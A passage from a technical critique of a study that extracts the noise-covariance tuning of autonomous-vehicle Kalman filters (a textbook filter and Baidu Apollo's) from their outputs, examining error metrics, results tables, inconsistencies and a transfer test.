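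A small average parameter error can hide a serious difference if large entries dominate the average. Suppose the target's satellite covariance has diagonal entries of 0.01, 0.01 and 1 square metres, the last for altitude, and the copy has 0.04, 0.01 and 1. Dividing the average difference between entries by the average target entry gives an error of only about 0.03. But with a predicted variance of 0.01 square metres, the gain in the first direction is 0.5 for the target and 0.2 for the copy.

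### State error

The state error over $N$ steps is

$$\mathrm{SER} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{x}_i - \hat{x}'_i\rVert^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues define their measure of copy quality for the whole state vector but give the results in metres, so they probably compared positions only. A good score would then be little evidence of how well the copy estimates velocity, heading or the sensor biases.

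Squaring gives rare large differences a lot of weight. If a copy is 10 centimetres from the target at 99 steps and 5 metres away at one, the state error is 0.51 metres. A copy that is always 51 centimetres away has the same error but would be much worse to drive with most of the time. Also reporting the median and largest differences would distinguish the two copies.

The more basic problem is that the target and the copy track the same car, so any two decent estimators will produce similar estimates because both are close to the truth. Similarly, two classifiers that are each right on 95% of the same images must agree on at least 90% of them, even if neither is a copy of the other.

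The single-state filter from the earlier examples shows how close differently tuned filters can be. Suppose that between fixes the measured motion has an error with variance $q$, and each fix has an error with variance $r$. For two filters with constant gains $a$ and $b$, define

$$V(a,b) = \frac{(1-a)(1-b)\,q + ab\,r}{1-(1-a)(1-b)} .$$

The first filter's error has variance $V(a,a)$, and the mean squared distance between the filters is $V(a,a)+V(b,b)-2V(a,b)$. The table uses standard deviations of 5 centimetres for the fixes and 3.5 for the motion.

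| | Target | Copy | Untuned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio $Q/R$ | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Error against the truth | 3.5 cm | 4.1 cm | 5.0 cm |
| State error against the target | 0 | 2.2 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Move after a fix 1 m from the prediction | 50 cm | 80 cm | 20 cm |

The copy's ratio is more than six times too high, but its state error is only 2.2 centimetres, so the extraction would look successful if judged by state error alone.

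### Baselines

The last column of the table helps readers interpret the state error. Without any extraction, the untuned filter, whose ratio is ten times too low, differs from the target by 3.5 centimetres. The copy removes only 39% of that difference.

A textbook filter with arbitrary settings is an easy baseline to beat. A more demanding baseline is the same filter after a rival has tuned it on its own recordings, which it could do without the target's output. An extracted copy has to be closer to the target than this tuned filter is. Zhang and colleagues compare Apollo's filter with their textbook filter on the same recordings, which is a useful but less demanding baseline.

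A copy's score may also have an upper limit. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier with the target's own training set-up and random seeds, the copies agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images, because the graphics processor's arithmetic varies slightly between runs. Apollo's filter runs predictions and updates in parallel threads, so its output might also vary. Running the filter twice on the same recording would show any such variation, which would limit how closely a copy could be expected to match it.

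### Comparing gains

It is better to compare gains than covariances because gains determine the estimates directly. Different values of $Q$ and $R$ that produce the same estimates from the same readings also produce the same gains, so a copy that reproduces the estimates exactly gets a perfect score even if its $Q$ and $R$ differ from the original's.

Comparing gains also shows how much an error in $Q/R$ affects the filter. When $Q$ is much smaller than $R$, the settled gain of a single-state filter is roughly the square root of $Q/R$. (A theorem in *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) gives a similar square-root law for a filter that tracks the rate of random events.) Raising the ratio from 0.01 to 0.04 increases the gain from 0.095 to 0.18, so a copy whose ratio is four times too high has a gain slightly less than twice the correct value.

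A filter with several states has a matrix of gains in mixed units. If the gains settle, engineers can instead compare the filter's poles, which don't depend on the units. The poles are the eigenvalues of $(I-KH)F$ and describe how quickly the effect of an old reading fades. *A Kalman Filter-Based Tracking Loop Design for Real-Time Aerospace GNSS Applications* (2026) links the tuning of a satellite receiver's filter to its poles and zeros. In the single-state example, the only pole is $1-K$, so after three fixes an old error has shrunk to 12.5% in the target and to 0.8% in the copy. A vehicle's gains change with its motion, so a comparison would have to cover every update of a recording.

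The target's gains are normally hidden, so this comparison requires running the target on shifted fixes, which is possible with Apollo's compiled filter. The outlier test must treat the original and shifted fixes the same way.

### Comparing innovations

Target and copy receive the same measurement $z_k$, so the difference between their innovations is just the difference between their predictions, converted into sensor units. Comparing raw innovations therefore adds little to the state error. Their normalized size is more informative. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, gives the standard definition of the normalized innovation squared (NIS),

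$$\mathrm{NIS} = r_k^{\top}S_k^{-1}r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the innovation and $S_k$ is the variance the filter expects it to have. If the filter's model and covariances are right, the mean equals the number of values in the measurement.

The mean normalized innovation squared (NIS) depends on the absolute scale of the covariances. If two filters produce the same estimates but one has covariances ten times larger, its mean NIS is one tenth as large. The attacker can calculate the copy's NIS from sensor data but needs the target's innovation covariance, $S_k$, to compare it with the target's NIS. Without the target's $S_k$, a mean of 1 indicates only that the copy's covariances fit the real noise, not that they match the manufacturer's.

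Outlier tests distort the mean NIS. If a filter discards readings whose NIS exceeds a threshold, Or proves that the mean NIS of the remaining readings is too low even when the tuning is perfect. For a single-valued measurement and the usual threshold of 3.841, Or's formula gives a mean of 0.76 instead of 1. Someone who overlooked this would conclude that $R$ was too large and reduce it. In Or's tracking simulation, tuning by the uncorrected NIS led to a biased $R$, and correcting for the threshold kept $R$ close to the true value.

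A related statistic, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES), replaces the innovation with the state error and $S_k$ with the covariance $P$. It requires the true state, but it tests the copy's estimate of its own uncertainty. NEES and NIS work best together. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports a drone-tracking filter whose NEES was 23.29 instead of the expected 4, while its NIS was too low. A wrongly scaled $R$ could not explain both errors, because changing the scale moves NEES and NIS in the same direction.

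According to *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024), NEES should be averaged over many simulated runs because one run is not enough to judge a filter. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) notes that NEES penalizes overconfidence and excessive caution unequally. If the expected value is 6, a covariance four times too small gives 24, and one four times too large gives 1.5.

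A single total can also hide where the problem is. The freely tuned filter of Lee and colleagues was overconfident mostly in its velocity estimates, which had a NEES of 12.2 against an expected 3. The NEES for position was 3.3, so a test of position alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Faults and outages

Ordinary drives are a weak test because the sensors mostly agree, so any reasonable weighting gives similar results. In the table of three filters, a single fix 1 metre from the prediction separates copy and target by 30 centimetres, about 14 times their usual distance. This assumes neither has an outlier test. If they do, the comparison shows whether they reject the same fixes. The fault that offsets the fix should be short, because if the offset persists, both filters converge on the same wrong position and the gap narrows to 21 centimetres at the second fix and 12 at the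 third.

Copies of neural networks also agree less with their targets on unusual inputs. In the experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, copies trained with different random seeds agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but only 67.1% of images altered to mislead the target and 60.2% of random noise images. A surrogate that uses the Kalman equations should match its target better on unusual inputs because most of its structure is correct for all inputs, but only if the target has no special rules for unusual readings.

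Cutting off all satellite and lidar fixes tests other parts of the state. Both filters then add up the same IMU readings, and any difference in velocity, heading or bias makes their position estimates diverge. If their accelerometer biases differ by 0.01 metres per second squared, the positions move apart by half a metre in 10 seconds and 18 metres in a minute. The noise covariances affect how well each filter estimates the biases before the outage and how strongly it reacts to the first fix afterwards, but have no further effect on the estimate during the outage.

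### Closed-loop driving

All these tests use recorded sensor readings, so the copy's mistakes do not affect the readings that follow. A rival needs an estimator that can steer a car, so the rival must test the copy in a simulator or on a track, with its estimates fed to the controller.

Two copies with the same state error can make the car behave very differently. Suppose both have a state error of 10 centimetres, but one copy's position estimate is always to the left of the target's, while the other's alternates between left and right. The first would make the car drive slightly off its line. With the Stanley rule and settings used earlier, the second would swing the steering back and forth by about 0.6 degrees either side of the correct angle.

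Suitable measures are the vehicle's distance from the lane centre, the number of lane departures and the smoothness of the steering. The target should drive the same route with the same controller as the copy, because a controller that tolerates estimation errors can make a poor estimator look good. Zhang and colleagues had no access to a suitable vehicle and did not test their copies on the road.

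### Transfer to the target

An attacker can also study a copy to learn about the target, which Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance. The natural test is whether findings about the copy also hold for the target. An investigator looks for conditions in which the copy's estimate is wrong, then checks whether the target's estimate is wrong in the same conditions.

A test of whether failures found on a copy also occur on the target needs a baseline, because Kalman filters share many weaknesses. If 40 of 50 failures found on the copy occur on the target, but so do 35 of 50 found on a textbook filter, extraction has added little. Kim and colleagues tested their drone surrogates by transfer, but compared them only with methods that used no surrogate. Success in that comparison shows that a surrogate helps, but provides much less evidence about how faithful it has to be. Zhang and colleagues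 mention a transfer experiment with their extracted filter but left out the results for lack of space.

| Metric | Data needed | What a good score shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | The target's true covariances | The copy has nearly the same average tuning | That every important entry is right |
| State error | Both estimates on the same drive | The copy stays close to the target on such drives | That the tuning is right, or that extraction was needed |
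| State error relative to a baseline | The same, plus a filter tuned without the target | Extraction brought the copy closer to the target | Behaviour on other kinds of drive |
| Gains | The target's gains, or the ability to run it on altered inputs | Both filters weight the sensors alike | The absolute scale of the covariances |
| NIS | Innovations and their expected variance | The copy's covariances suit the real noise | That they match the target's, unless the target's NIS is known |
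| NEES | The true state over many runs | The copy's uncertainty is realistic | That the copy resembles the target |
| Brief sensor faults | The target's output with faulty readings | Both react alike when sensors disagree | Behaviour under untested faults |
| Outages | The target's output without fixes | Velocity, heading and biases match | That the gains match in normal driving |
| Closed-loop driving | A simulator or car, and a controller | The copy is usable in a vehicle | Fidelity to the target |
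| Transfer | Access to the target for checking | Weaknesses of the copy are also the target's | That the copy has all of the target's weaknesses |

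## Experiments on a filter whose parameters are known

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a textbook filter of their own so that they could calculate a copy's parameter error. They call this filter Sola-ESKF after Joan Solà, whose tutorial supplied its equations. The copy uses the same equations, and the researchers describe only one implementation of them, so the target and the copy probably ran the same code with different covariances.

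The Sola filter is close to the easiest target for an attacker because its structure is fully known and, for the two attackers in the car, its recorded outputs contain no added noise. A perfect copy is possible in principle, so any error in the copy comes from the training or from parameters the data don't determine.

The filter's tuning also differs from a manufacturer's. The entries of its $R$ matrices are around 0.00001, which in square metres corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 millimetres. Satellite fixes and lidar matching are less precise than that. The filter can still work because its estimates depend only on the ratios between $Q$ and $R$.

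### The recordings

The sensor data come from KAIST Complex Urban, a public collection of 31 drives by a mapping vehicle, 19 in city centres and 12 on highways. Zhang and colleagues used five of them: local07, local08, local31, highway06 and highway17. They say their two target filters did not work reliably on the other 26. The five drives had the lowest average uncertainty within their categories in an earlier analysis by Shen and colleagues. The selection therefore favours drives with good sensor data, on which two differently tuned filters tend to agree.

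The researchers trained each copy on 1,000 consecutive measurements from one drive, about 25 seconds of driving, starting at a random point between the 1,001st and the 10,000th measurement. They tested it on measurements 1,001 to 15,000 of each of the other four drives, or roughly six minutes per drive. This range covers nearly half of local08 but only 7% of highway06.

### Results for the three attackers

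| Attacker | Training drive | Parameter error | State error, range over four drives (m) | State error, mean (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | local08 | 0.0135 | 0.042–0.089 | 0.069 |
| Full access | highway17 | 0.0130 | 0.029–0.073 | 0.046 |
| Commands only | local08 | 0.0098 | 0.018–0.036 | 0.027 |
| Commands only | highway17 | 0.0021 | 0.013–0.036 | 0.023 |
| Follower, exponential noise | local08 | 4.54 | 1.24–3.15 | 1.87 |
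| Follower, exponential noise | highway17 | 4.62 | 1.43–4.19 | 2.70 |
| Follower, gamma noise | local08 | 3.99 | 1.21–2.57 | 1.80 |
| Follower, gamma noise | highway17 | 4.31 | 0.58–5.67 | 2.30 |
| Follower, Rayleigh noise | local08 | 5.89 | 1.11–4.24 | 2.20 |
| Follower, Rayleigh noise | highway17 | 4.25 | 0.88–4.11 | 2.25 |

These figures come from the study's results table, which the study's text contradicts in several places. The second training drive is highway06 in the text but highway17 in the table, which lists highway06 among the drives used to test those copies. The second parameter error for full access is 0.01483 in the text but 0.01297 in the table, and the lowest state error is 0.042 metres in the text but 0.029 metres in the table. The text also puts the follower's state errors between 1.26 and 3.07 metres, which is exactly the follower's range in the separate table for Apollo's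 filter, so that sentence probably describes the wrong experiment.

Both attackers in the car trained copies that matched the target filter to within centimetres, and the choice of training drive made little difference. A copy trained on 25 seconds of highway driving also worked in the city, as one would expect if training recovers the filter's constants rather than patterns specific to one road.

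However, the two error measures are only loosely related. With commands only, the parameter error was almost five times lower after training on highway17 than on local08, but the mean state error was only 16% lower. At this level, something other than the average covariance error seems to limit how closely the state estimates match.

A rough calculation supports this. If every covariance is within 1% of its true value, $Q/R$ is off by at most about 2%, and the settled gain of a single-state filter by at most about 1%. With that gain error, the target and copy differ by about 1 centimetre when fixes persistently fall 1 metre from the prediction. For state errors of 3 to 9 centimetres, fixes would have to fall persistently several metres from the prediction. Alternatively, a few parameter errors may be much larger than the average, or the two filters may have started the test with different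 values of $P$.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how far the surrogate was from the target before training, so it is unclear how much of the agreement the attack produced.

### Why commands alone did better than full access

The command-only attacker had a lower state error than the full-access attacker in all eight pairings of training and test drive. Zhang and colleagues had expected the opposite. They speculate that the commands help training because "controllers also handle noises".

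The commands cannot contain more information about the filter than the states do, because a full-access attacker could feed the observed states into the same controller and train on the resulting commands. The explanation about noise is also doubtful, since the researchers describe no added noise for either attacker. Any real advantage must come from the way the surrogate trains.

One possible explanation is that the two attackers train on different losses. The full-access attacker's loss covers all 16 values of the state, including velocity and sensor biases. The command-only attacker's loss depends almost entirely on the position output, and the state error, given in metres, probably measures position too. Training almost entirely on position could therefore lower the state error without improving the rest of the state. This would explain the command-only attacker's lower state error better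 than its lower parameter error.

Chance could also explain the differences between the attackers. Each row of the results table appears to come from a single training run on a randomly chosen stretch of road. In a separate test with full access, the parameter error varied between 0.010 and 0.020, with no clear trend, as the researchers lengthened the recording from 1,000 to 5,000 measurements. The gap between the attackers on local08 (0.0135 against 0.0098) is smaller than that variation, but the gap on highway17 is larger.

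The best evidence comes from a test in which the researchers trained the surrogate from 50 random starting values in each of several ranges. They seem to have varied $Q$ and $R$ separately. The table gives the average parameter error after training on local08.

| Starting values | Full access | Commands only |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| $Q$ between 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.095 |
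| $Q$ between 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.124 |
| $Q$ between 0.1 and 1 | 0.140 | 0.173 |
| $R$ between 0.000001 and 0.00001 | 0.039 | 0.122 |
| $R$ between 0.00001 and 0.0001 | 0.105 | 0.166 |
| $R$ between 0.0001 and 0.001 | 0.921 | 0.503 |

With random starting values, the attacker with full access, who sees the estimator's output, did better in five of the six ranges, as would usually be expected, and by a factor of nearly ten in one of them. The command-only attacker's advantage therefore seems to depend on the original starting values.

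### One controller for both filters

The command-only attacker in these experiments probably had another advantage, because the target and the surrogate appear to have shared the researchers' 213 lines of controller code. If both used the same gains, a surrogate with the right covariances would produce exactly the same commands as the target.

The target and the surrogate share a controller in this experiment, so every difference between their commands comes from the estimator. A real attacker would have to work out whether each difference came from the estimator or the controller. The experiment therefore does not test the study's claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the target's controller. A suitable test would generate the target's commands with Apollo's linear-quadratic regulator and train the surrogate with the Stanley rule.

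Zhang's thesis comes closest to such a test by changing the starting values of two gains in the surrogate controller. The parameter error with the original gains was 0.0098.

| Gain | Starting range | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|
| $K_{pp}$, on distance from the path | 0.1–1 | 0.010 |
| $K_{pp}$ | 1–10 | 0.051 |
| $K_{pp}$ | 10–100 | 7.34 |
| $K_{pa}$, on the gap to maximum speed | 0.01–0.1 | 0.031 |
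| $K_{pa}$ | 0.1–1 | 0.362 |
| $K_{pa}$ | 1–10 | 16.85 |

An error of 16.85 means that at least one recovered covariance was almost 18 times its true value, or more. A wrong acceleration gain $K_{pa}$ increases the error most, even though the loss weights acceleration only a hundredth as much as position. Zhang does not explain why. An attacker who guesses poorly about throttle and brake control can therefore recover a badly wrong tuning even with a good steering model.

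### The follower's noise

Zhang and colleagues considered normally distributed noise too simple for the follower and took their three distributions from a survey of noise in digital images. An exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$ has mean $1/\lambda$ and the same standard deviation. For a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$, the mean is $\alpha/\beta$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha}/\beta$. For a Rayleigh distribution with scale $\sigma$, they are $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$ and $\sigma\sqrt{(4-\pi)/2}$. The published settings give these values:

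| Noise | Setting for inputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Setting for commands | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $\lambda=10$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | $\lambda=1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gamma | $\alpha=0.1,\ \beta=2$ | 0.05 | 0.16 | $\alpha=1,\ \beta=2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rayleigh | $\sigma=0.05$ | 0.063 | 0.033 | $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.63 | 0.33 |

A gamma distribution with a shape of 1 is an exponential distribution, so the first two kinds of command noise differ only in size.

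Because the noise is always positive, its mean acts as a constant offset. With Rayleigh noise, this offset accounts for 79% of the mean squared error, and a longer recording doesn't reduce it. Errors centered on zero would largely cancel out. With a standard deviation of 1, their average over 1,000 independent measurements would shrink to about 0.03.

An offset in the sensor readings may be easier to handle than ordinary noise. If satellite and lidar positions all shift by 10 centimetres, the estimate shifts by the same amount and the gains don't change. The filter also has states for accelerometer and gyroscope bias, which can absorb a constant offset in the IMU readings. An offset in the commands is harder to handle. Even a surrogate with exactly the right covariances would produce commands that differed from the recorded ones by 0.5 to 1 on average, and training would adjust $Q$ and $R$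 to reduce that difference.

The follower's parameter errors were between 4 and 6. An underestimate can't have an error above 1, so some covariances must have come out at least five times their true values. Zhang and colleagues expected this, arguing that the parameters have to change to tolerate the noise. That is reasonable as filter design, but it means the follower is no longer recovering the target's tuning. Exponential noise on a position adds a variance of 0.01 square metres, about a thousand times the target's $R$. The best covariances for such data differ from the manufacturer's and would work badly in a car with clean sensors.

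The researchers call the follower's state error comparable to the metre-level errors of academic filters, but the academic filters' errors are measured from the true position, not from the target.

A full-access copy trained on only 100 clean measurements, about two and a half seconds of driving, is a better comparison. Its state error was 0.59 metres. The follower's error was higher in 23 of 24 tests and 0.58 metres in the other.

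### How much data the attack needs

Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the training sequence for the full-access attacker, using local08 for training and highway17 for testing.

| Measurements | Parameter error | State error (m) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.438 | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 0.127 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.03 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 4.2 |
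| 3,000 | 0.013 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

The errors fall steeply up to 1,000 measurements and then level off. A sequence of 100 measurements contains only one or two satellite fixes, which is hardly enough to determine how the filter weights them, while a sequence of 1,000 contains about 17.

The state error for 1,000 measurements is 0.03 metres here but 0.089 metres in the main results, although the training drive, test drive and number of measurements are the same and the parameter errors in the two results match to five decimal places. The lower figure may be the error on the training data, which was 0.026 metres in another test on local08. If the whole column shows training error, it reveals little about performance on a new drive.

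Neither recording time nor computing time is the obstacle for an attacker with clean data. Using 50 times as many measurements lengthened training by only about 50%. Most of each pass, roughly 165 of 198 seconds for 1,000 measurements, seems to be spent on work that does not depend on sequence length, so better code could probably make the attack much faster.

### Starting values and the missing scale

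A parameter error near 0.01 is surprising because the estimates do not determine the overall scale of the covariances. Let $\theta_i$ stand for the variances in $Q$ and $R$. Once the effect of the initial covariance has faded, multiplying all of them by the same number $c$ leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, so $L(c\theta)=L(\theta)$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$\sum_i \theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i} = 0 .$$

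The gradient therefore has no component in the direction that scales all the variances together, so training can correct their ratios but not their overall size.

The starting values could have supplied the scale. Zhang and colleagues say in one passage that they took these values from Solà's tutorial, on which the target is also based. If $R$ started close to its true value, it would have stayed there, because its learning rate is a hundredth of $Q$'s. Training would then have adjusted $Q$ to fit $R$, giving the correct scale. The test with random starting values is consistent with this explanation. For the full-access attacker, changing the starting value of $Q$ made almost no difference in two of three ranges, but changing that of $R$ always raised the error.

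The initial covariance is the other possible source of information about the scale. The surrogate needs a value of $P$ at the start of the training sequence, and the published algorithm does not specify one. The researchers had written the target, so they could have used its $P$ or something close to it. The first few gains would then reveal the scale, but a real attacker would not have that value of $P$.

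Multiplying all the starting covariances, including $P$, by ten and training again could distinguish these explanations from true recovery. If the scale is not identifiable, the copy should match the target's estimates as well as before, but with a parameter error of about 9. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

The reported error for distant starting values is also too low for the published training settings. The true entries of $Q$ are around 0.01, and the published learning rates let each parameter move by about 0.014 in total. Starting values drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 1 average 0.55, so training could not have brought most of them near the true values. Even if the true values were as high as 0.1, the average parameter error over the four matrices should have been above 1, but the reported error is 0.14. The learning rates, the number of updates or the starting ranges must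 have differed from the published description.

The number of runs also suggests different settings. Fifty runs for each combination of six ranges and two attackers make 600 runs. At 3.9 hours each, they would take about 96 days on the one graphics card the researchers list.

Zhang and colleagues have published the code, which might resolve these questions. The study appeared at ACSAC, a conference that invites authors to submit software for evaluation, but TaskMaster is not in *Artifacts*, ACSAC's list of the software that passed. Submission is voluntary, so the absence doesn't suggest a fault, but the list provides no outside check on the numbers.

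### Training four parameters or 45

TaskMaster describes $Q$ with four numbers. To find out what this simplification gains, Zhang and colleagues trained a second version with 45 numbers, which form a full 3-by-3 block for each of position, velocity, orientation and the two biases. With full access on local08, the small version reached a training error of 0.026 metres after 200 passes over the data. The large version needed 400 passes to reach a similar error, and each pass took twice as long. Training took about 11 hours for the small version and 44 hours for the large one.

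The simplification saved time but did not improve the final fit. It was very unlikely to make the fit worse, because the target's $Q$ has the same four-number form. The researchers give no parameter error for the large version. That error would have been more informative, because a less restricted $Q$ can reproduce the same estimates with different entries. A large version that matched the states but not the true $Q$ would have demonstrated the identifiability problem directly.

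### System identification and recurrent networks

In the thesis's comparison with Matlab's system identification tool, both methods had full access to the Sola filter's inputs and outputs. The table gives the parameter errors.

| Training drive | Matlab: $Q$ | Matlab: satellite $R$ | Matlab: lidar $R$ | TaskMaster: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| local08 | 0.012 | 2.10 | 5.10 | 0.013 |
| highway17 | 0.014 | 4.35 | 5.31 | 0.013 |

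Averaging Matlab's parameter errors over the four matrices, as for TaskMaster, would give about 3.1 and 3.7, close to the follower's errors. Zhang's explanation, the nonlinear operations in the update step, does not account for the poor satellite covariance result, because the satellite update compares two positions and does not convert between representations of orientation. The size of the numbers may matter more. The entries of $R$ are about a thousand times smaller than those of $Q$, and a general-purpose optimizer can easily handle such small values badly unless the user rescales them.

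The thesis does not report Matlab's starting values or the state errors of its copies. If Matlab started further from the true values than TaskMaster did, the comparison mainly measures that difference. The comparison shows that an off-the-shelf tool did not work in one set-up, which is weaker than the claim that classical identification is unsuitable for this filter.

Zhang mentions two other ways of tuning a Kalman filter. A random search over the parameters had an error of 1.5, and a method based on the filter's mathematical properties reached an error below 1 in half the time. The thesis does not name the recording or the reference for these errors, so they can't be compared with TaskMaster's.

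The thesis gives no error figures for recurrent networks. Zhang built three networks, with five layers for the IMU data, two for the satellite data and four for the lidar data. Each layer has 705 parameters, so the total is about 7,800 instead of 13. The satellite network would have had about 1,400 parameters to learn from some 17 fixes in a standard training sequence. Longer sequences would have helped, but the graphics card ran out of memory above 25,000 measurements.

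The two accounts also describe different networks. The thesis gives the equations of a simple recurrent network, while the paper reports that an LSTM, which is designed to retain information for longer, did not work well. Neither account reports testing a network that receives the previous state estimate directly, although Zhang gives the lack of this access as a main reason for the failure.

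## Experiments on closed production software

The second target in the 2022 study was the compiled estimator from Baidu Apollo 2.5. Zhang and colleagues ran the same five recordings through it, trained surrogates on 1,000 measurements of its output from one recording, and tested them on the other four. Because Apollo's true covariances are secret, they could judge the surrogates only by state error.

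| Attacker | Training drive | State error, range over four drives (m) | State error, mean (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | local08 | 0.37–1.18 | 0.72 |
| Full access | highway17 | 0.68–0.95 | 0.81 |
| Commands only | local08 | 0.62–1.26 | 0.98 |
| Commands only | highway17 | 0.79–1.12 | 0.94 |
| Follower, exponential noise | local08 | 1.72–2.03 | 1.88 |
| Follower, exponential noise | highway17 | 1.27–2.41 | 1.77 |
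| Follower, gamma noise | local08 | 1.45–3.07 | 2.07 |
| Follower, gamma noise | highway17 | 1.26–1.90 | 1.54 |
| Follower, Rayleigh noise | local08 | 1.49–2.13 | 1.87 |
| Follower, Rayleigh noise | highway17 | 1.33–1.82 | 1.61 |

The means here are calculated from the study's individual results. Its text gives a mean of 2.67 metres for gamma noise after training on local08, but the four values average 2.07, so 2.67 is probably a misprint. The text also reports six errors above 1 metre for the two attackers in the car, but the table shows five.

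For those two attackers, the errors on the production filter are 10 to 40 times larger than on the textbook Sola filter, with the copies off by roughly 70 centimetres to a metre. The study's abstract introduces the question of whether outsiders can steal "production-grade" models and then gives centimetre-level accuracy as an example of success, but that figure comes from the Sola filter.

The attacker with full access had the lower error in six of the eight pairings of training and test drive, whereas on the Sola filter the attacker with only commands had the lower error in all eight. The difference between the two attackers is still uncertain. A separate test repeated one pairing (commands only, trained on local08, tested on highway17) with what appear to be the same settings and produced an error of 0.85 metres instead of 0.62. Chance variation of that size is nearly as large as the gap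 between the two attackers' averages.

The follower did about as well against Apollo as against the Sola filter, and somewhat better after training on highway17. An unfamiliar target should be harder to copy, so the added noise probably determines most of the follower's error. Training may produce a tuning that tolerates noise, whichever filter the follower is copying. Testing the follower's copy of the Sola filter against Apollo's output would show whether the copies contain anything specific to their targets.

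### Distance from an untuned filter and from the truth

To show that the copies are useful, Zhang and colleagues compared the untuned Sola filter with Apollo's on all five drives. The two were 5.31 to 12.60 metres apart, with an average of 8.63. They compared this average with 0.98 metres for the command-only copy trained on local08, but that figure excludes local08, the drive with the largest distance. On the same four drives, the untuned filter's average is 7.64 metres, so extraction reduced the distance by about 87% for the command-only attacker and 91% for the attacker with full access.

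This is a large improvement, but the starting point was very poor. Apollo's own error on local08 was 0.074 metres, so the untuned filter was more than 12 metres from the car's true position there. That is about as accurate as an ordinary satellite fix without corrections. The study does not compare the copies with a filter tuned by a rival without Apollo's output. Shen and colleagues tuned academic filters without that output and reported errors of 1.17 and 1.91 metres, though on a different recording.

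The local08 figures also give a range for each copy's error. The full-access copy trained on highway17 was 0.95 metres from Apollo on that drive. If Apollo was 0.074 metres from the truth over the same stretch, the copy's error was between 0.88 and 1.02 metres, about 12 to 14 times Apollo's. For the command-only copy, the same calculation gives 1.05 to 1.19 metres.

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so a sideways error of 0.9 metres would put it over the line. The copies were roughly as accurate as academic software that anyone can download and tune, and lacked the centimetre accuracy that makes Apollo's tuning valuable.

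Zhang and colleagues argue that a copy is still a useful starting point because a rival would need much less work to tune it further. That is plausible but untested. A test would compare how many recordings or hours of work an engineer needs to reach a given accuracy when starting from the copy and when starting from textbook values. The copy might even mislead the engineer, because if its covariances partly compensate for features of Apollo's filter that the surrogate lacks, they will be wrong once the engineer adds those features.

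### Dependence on the starting values

The researchers also varied the values from which training starts, for a command-only attacker who trains on local08 and tests on highway17.

| Starting values | State error (m) |
|---|---|
| Original values | 0.85 |
| $Q$ between 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.97 |
| $Q$ between 0.01 and 0.1 | 1.03 |
| $Q$ between 0.1 and 1 | 1.73 |
| $R$ between 0.000001 and 0.00001 | 0.88 |
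| $R$ between 0.00001 and 0.0001 | 2.43 |
| $R$ between 0.0001 and 0.001 | 5.64 |

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to start from another filter's tuning, and concluded that the answer "seems to be negative". Their results for $R$ suggest the opposite. With the largest starting values, the copy ended up 5.64 metres from Apollo, further than the untuned Sola filter's 5.31 metres on the same drive.

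Even the top of the highest range, 0.001 square metres, is not extreme. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres, which would be good for a satellite fix. An attacker who started from realistic sensor noise would probably do no better than the last row unless they also started with a proportionally larger $Q$. The good results in the main table therefore depend on starting values that happened to suit this training method.

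### The transfer test

A copy could also help an attacker interfere with a vehicle. Zhang's thesis includes one experiment on this, using a published attack that misleads the estimator with false sensor data. An attacker would normally have to find the settings for this attack by trial on the target. Zhang instead searched for the best settings on the copy and then applied them to the target. These settings worked in 100% of cases on the Sola filter and 7% on Apollo's.

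The first result is unsurprising because the copy and the Sola filter have the same equations and nearly the same covariances. The second suggests that the copy of Apollo's filter poorly predicts how the real one reacts when sensors disagree.

It is unclear whether even the 7% is due to extraction, because the thesis does not report how often settings chosen at random, or found on an untuned textbook filter, would work. It also doesn't give the success rate in this experiment for settings found on Apollo itself, which would show how much lower the rate was for settings found on the copy. The experiment used a single recording. Zhang thinks the copy was not close enough to the target and expects a better result from simulating more of the software around Apollo's filter. The thesis concludes that TaskMaster can help attacks on the estimator's integrity, but only the Sola result supports this.

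### Why the copies fell short

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger errors to parts of Apollo that they did not reproduce. They don't measure how much any part contributes, but their results and Apollo's documentation give some clues.

Apollo's outlier test, which the surrogate lacks, could explain occasional large errors and the failed transfer test. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap, because the errors were widespread. When the full-access copy was trained on highway17 and tested on local08, about 60% of locations had an error below 0.95 metres and about 5% had one above 2 metres. Roughly a third fell in between, which is too many for a few rejected fixes to explain easily.

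Timing could produce a more general error. Because Apollo's filter uses parallel threads, its output doesn't necessarily reflect the latest measurement, whereas the surrogate's always does. The recordings contain about one measurement every 25 milliseconds. If one sequence of estimates lagged the other by 40 milliseconds, the estimated positions would differ by 40 centimetres at 36 kilometres per hour and by 1.1 metres at 100.

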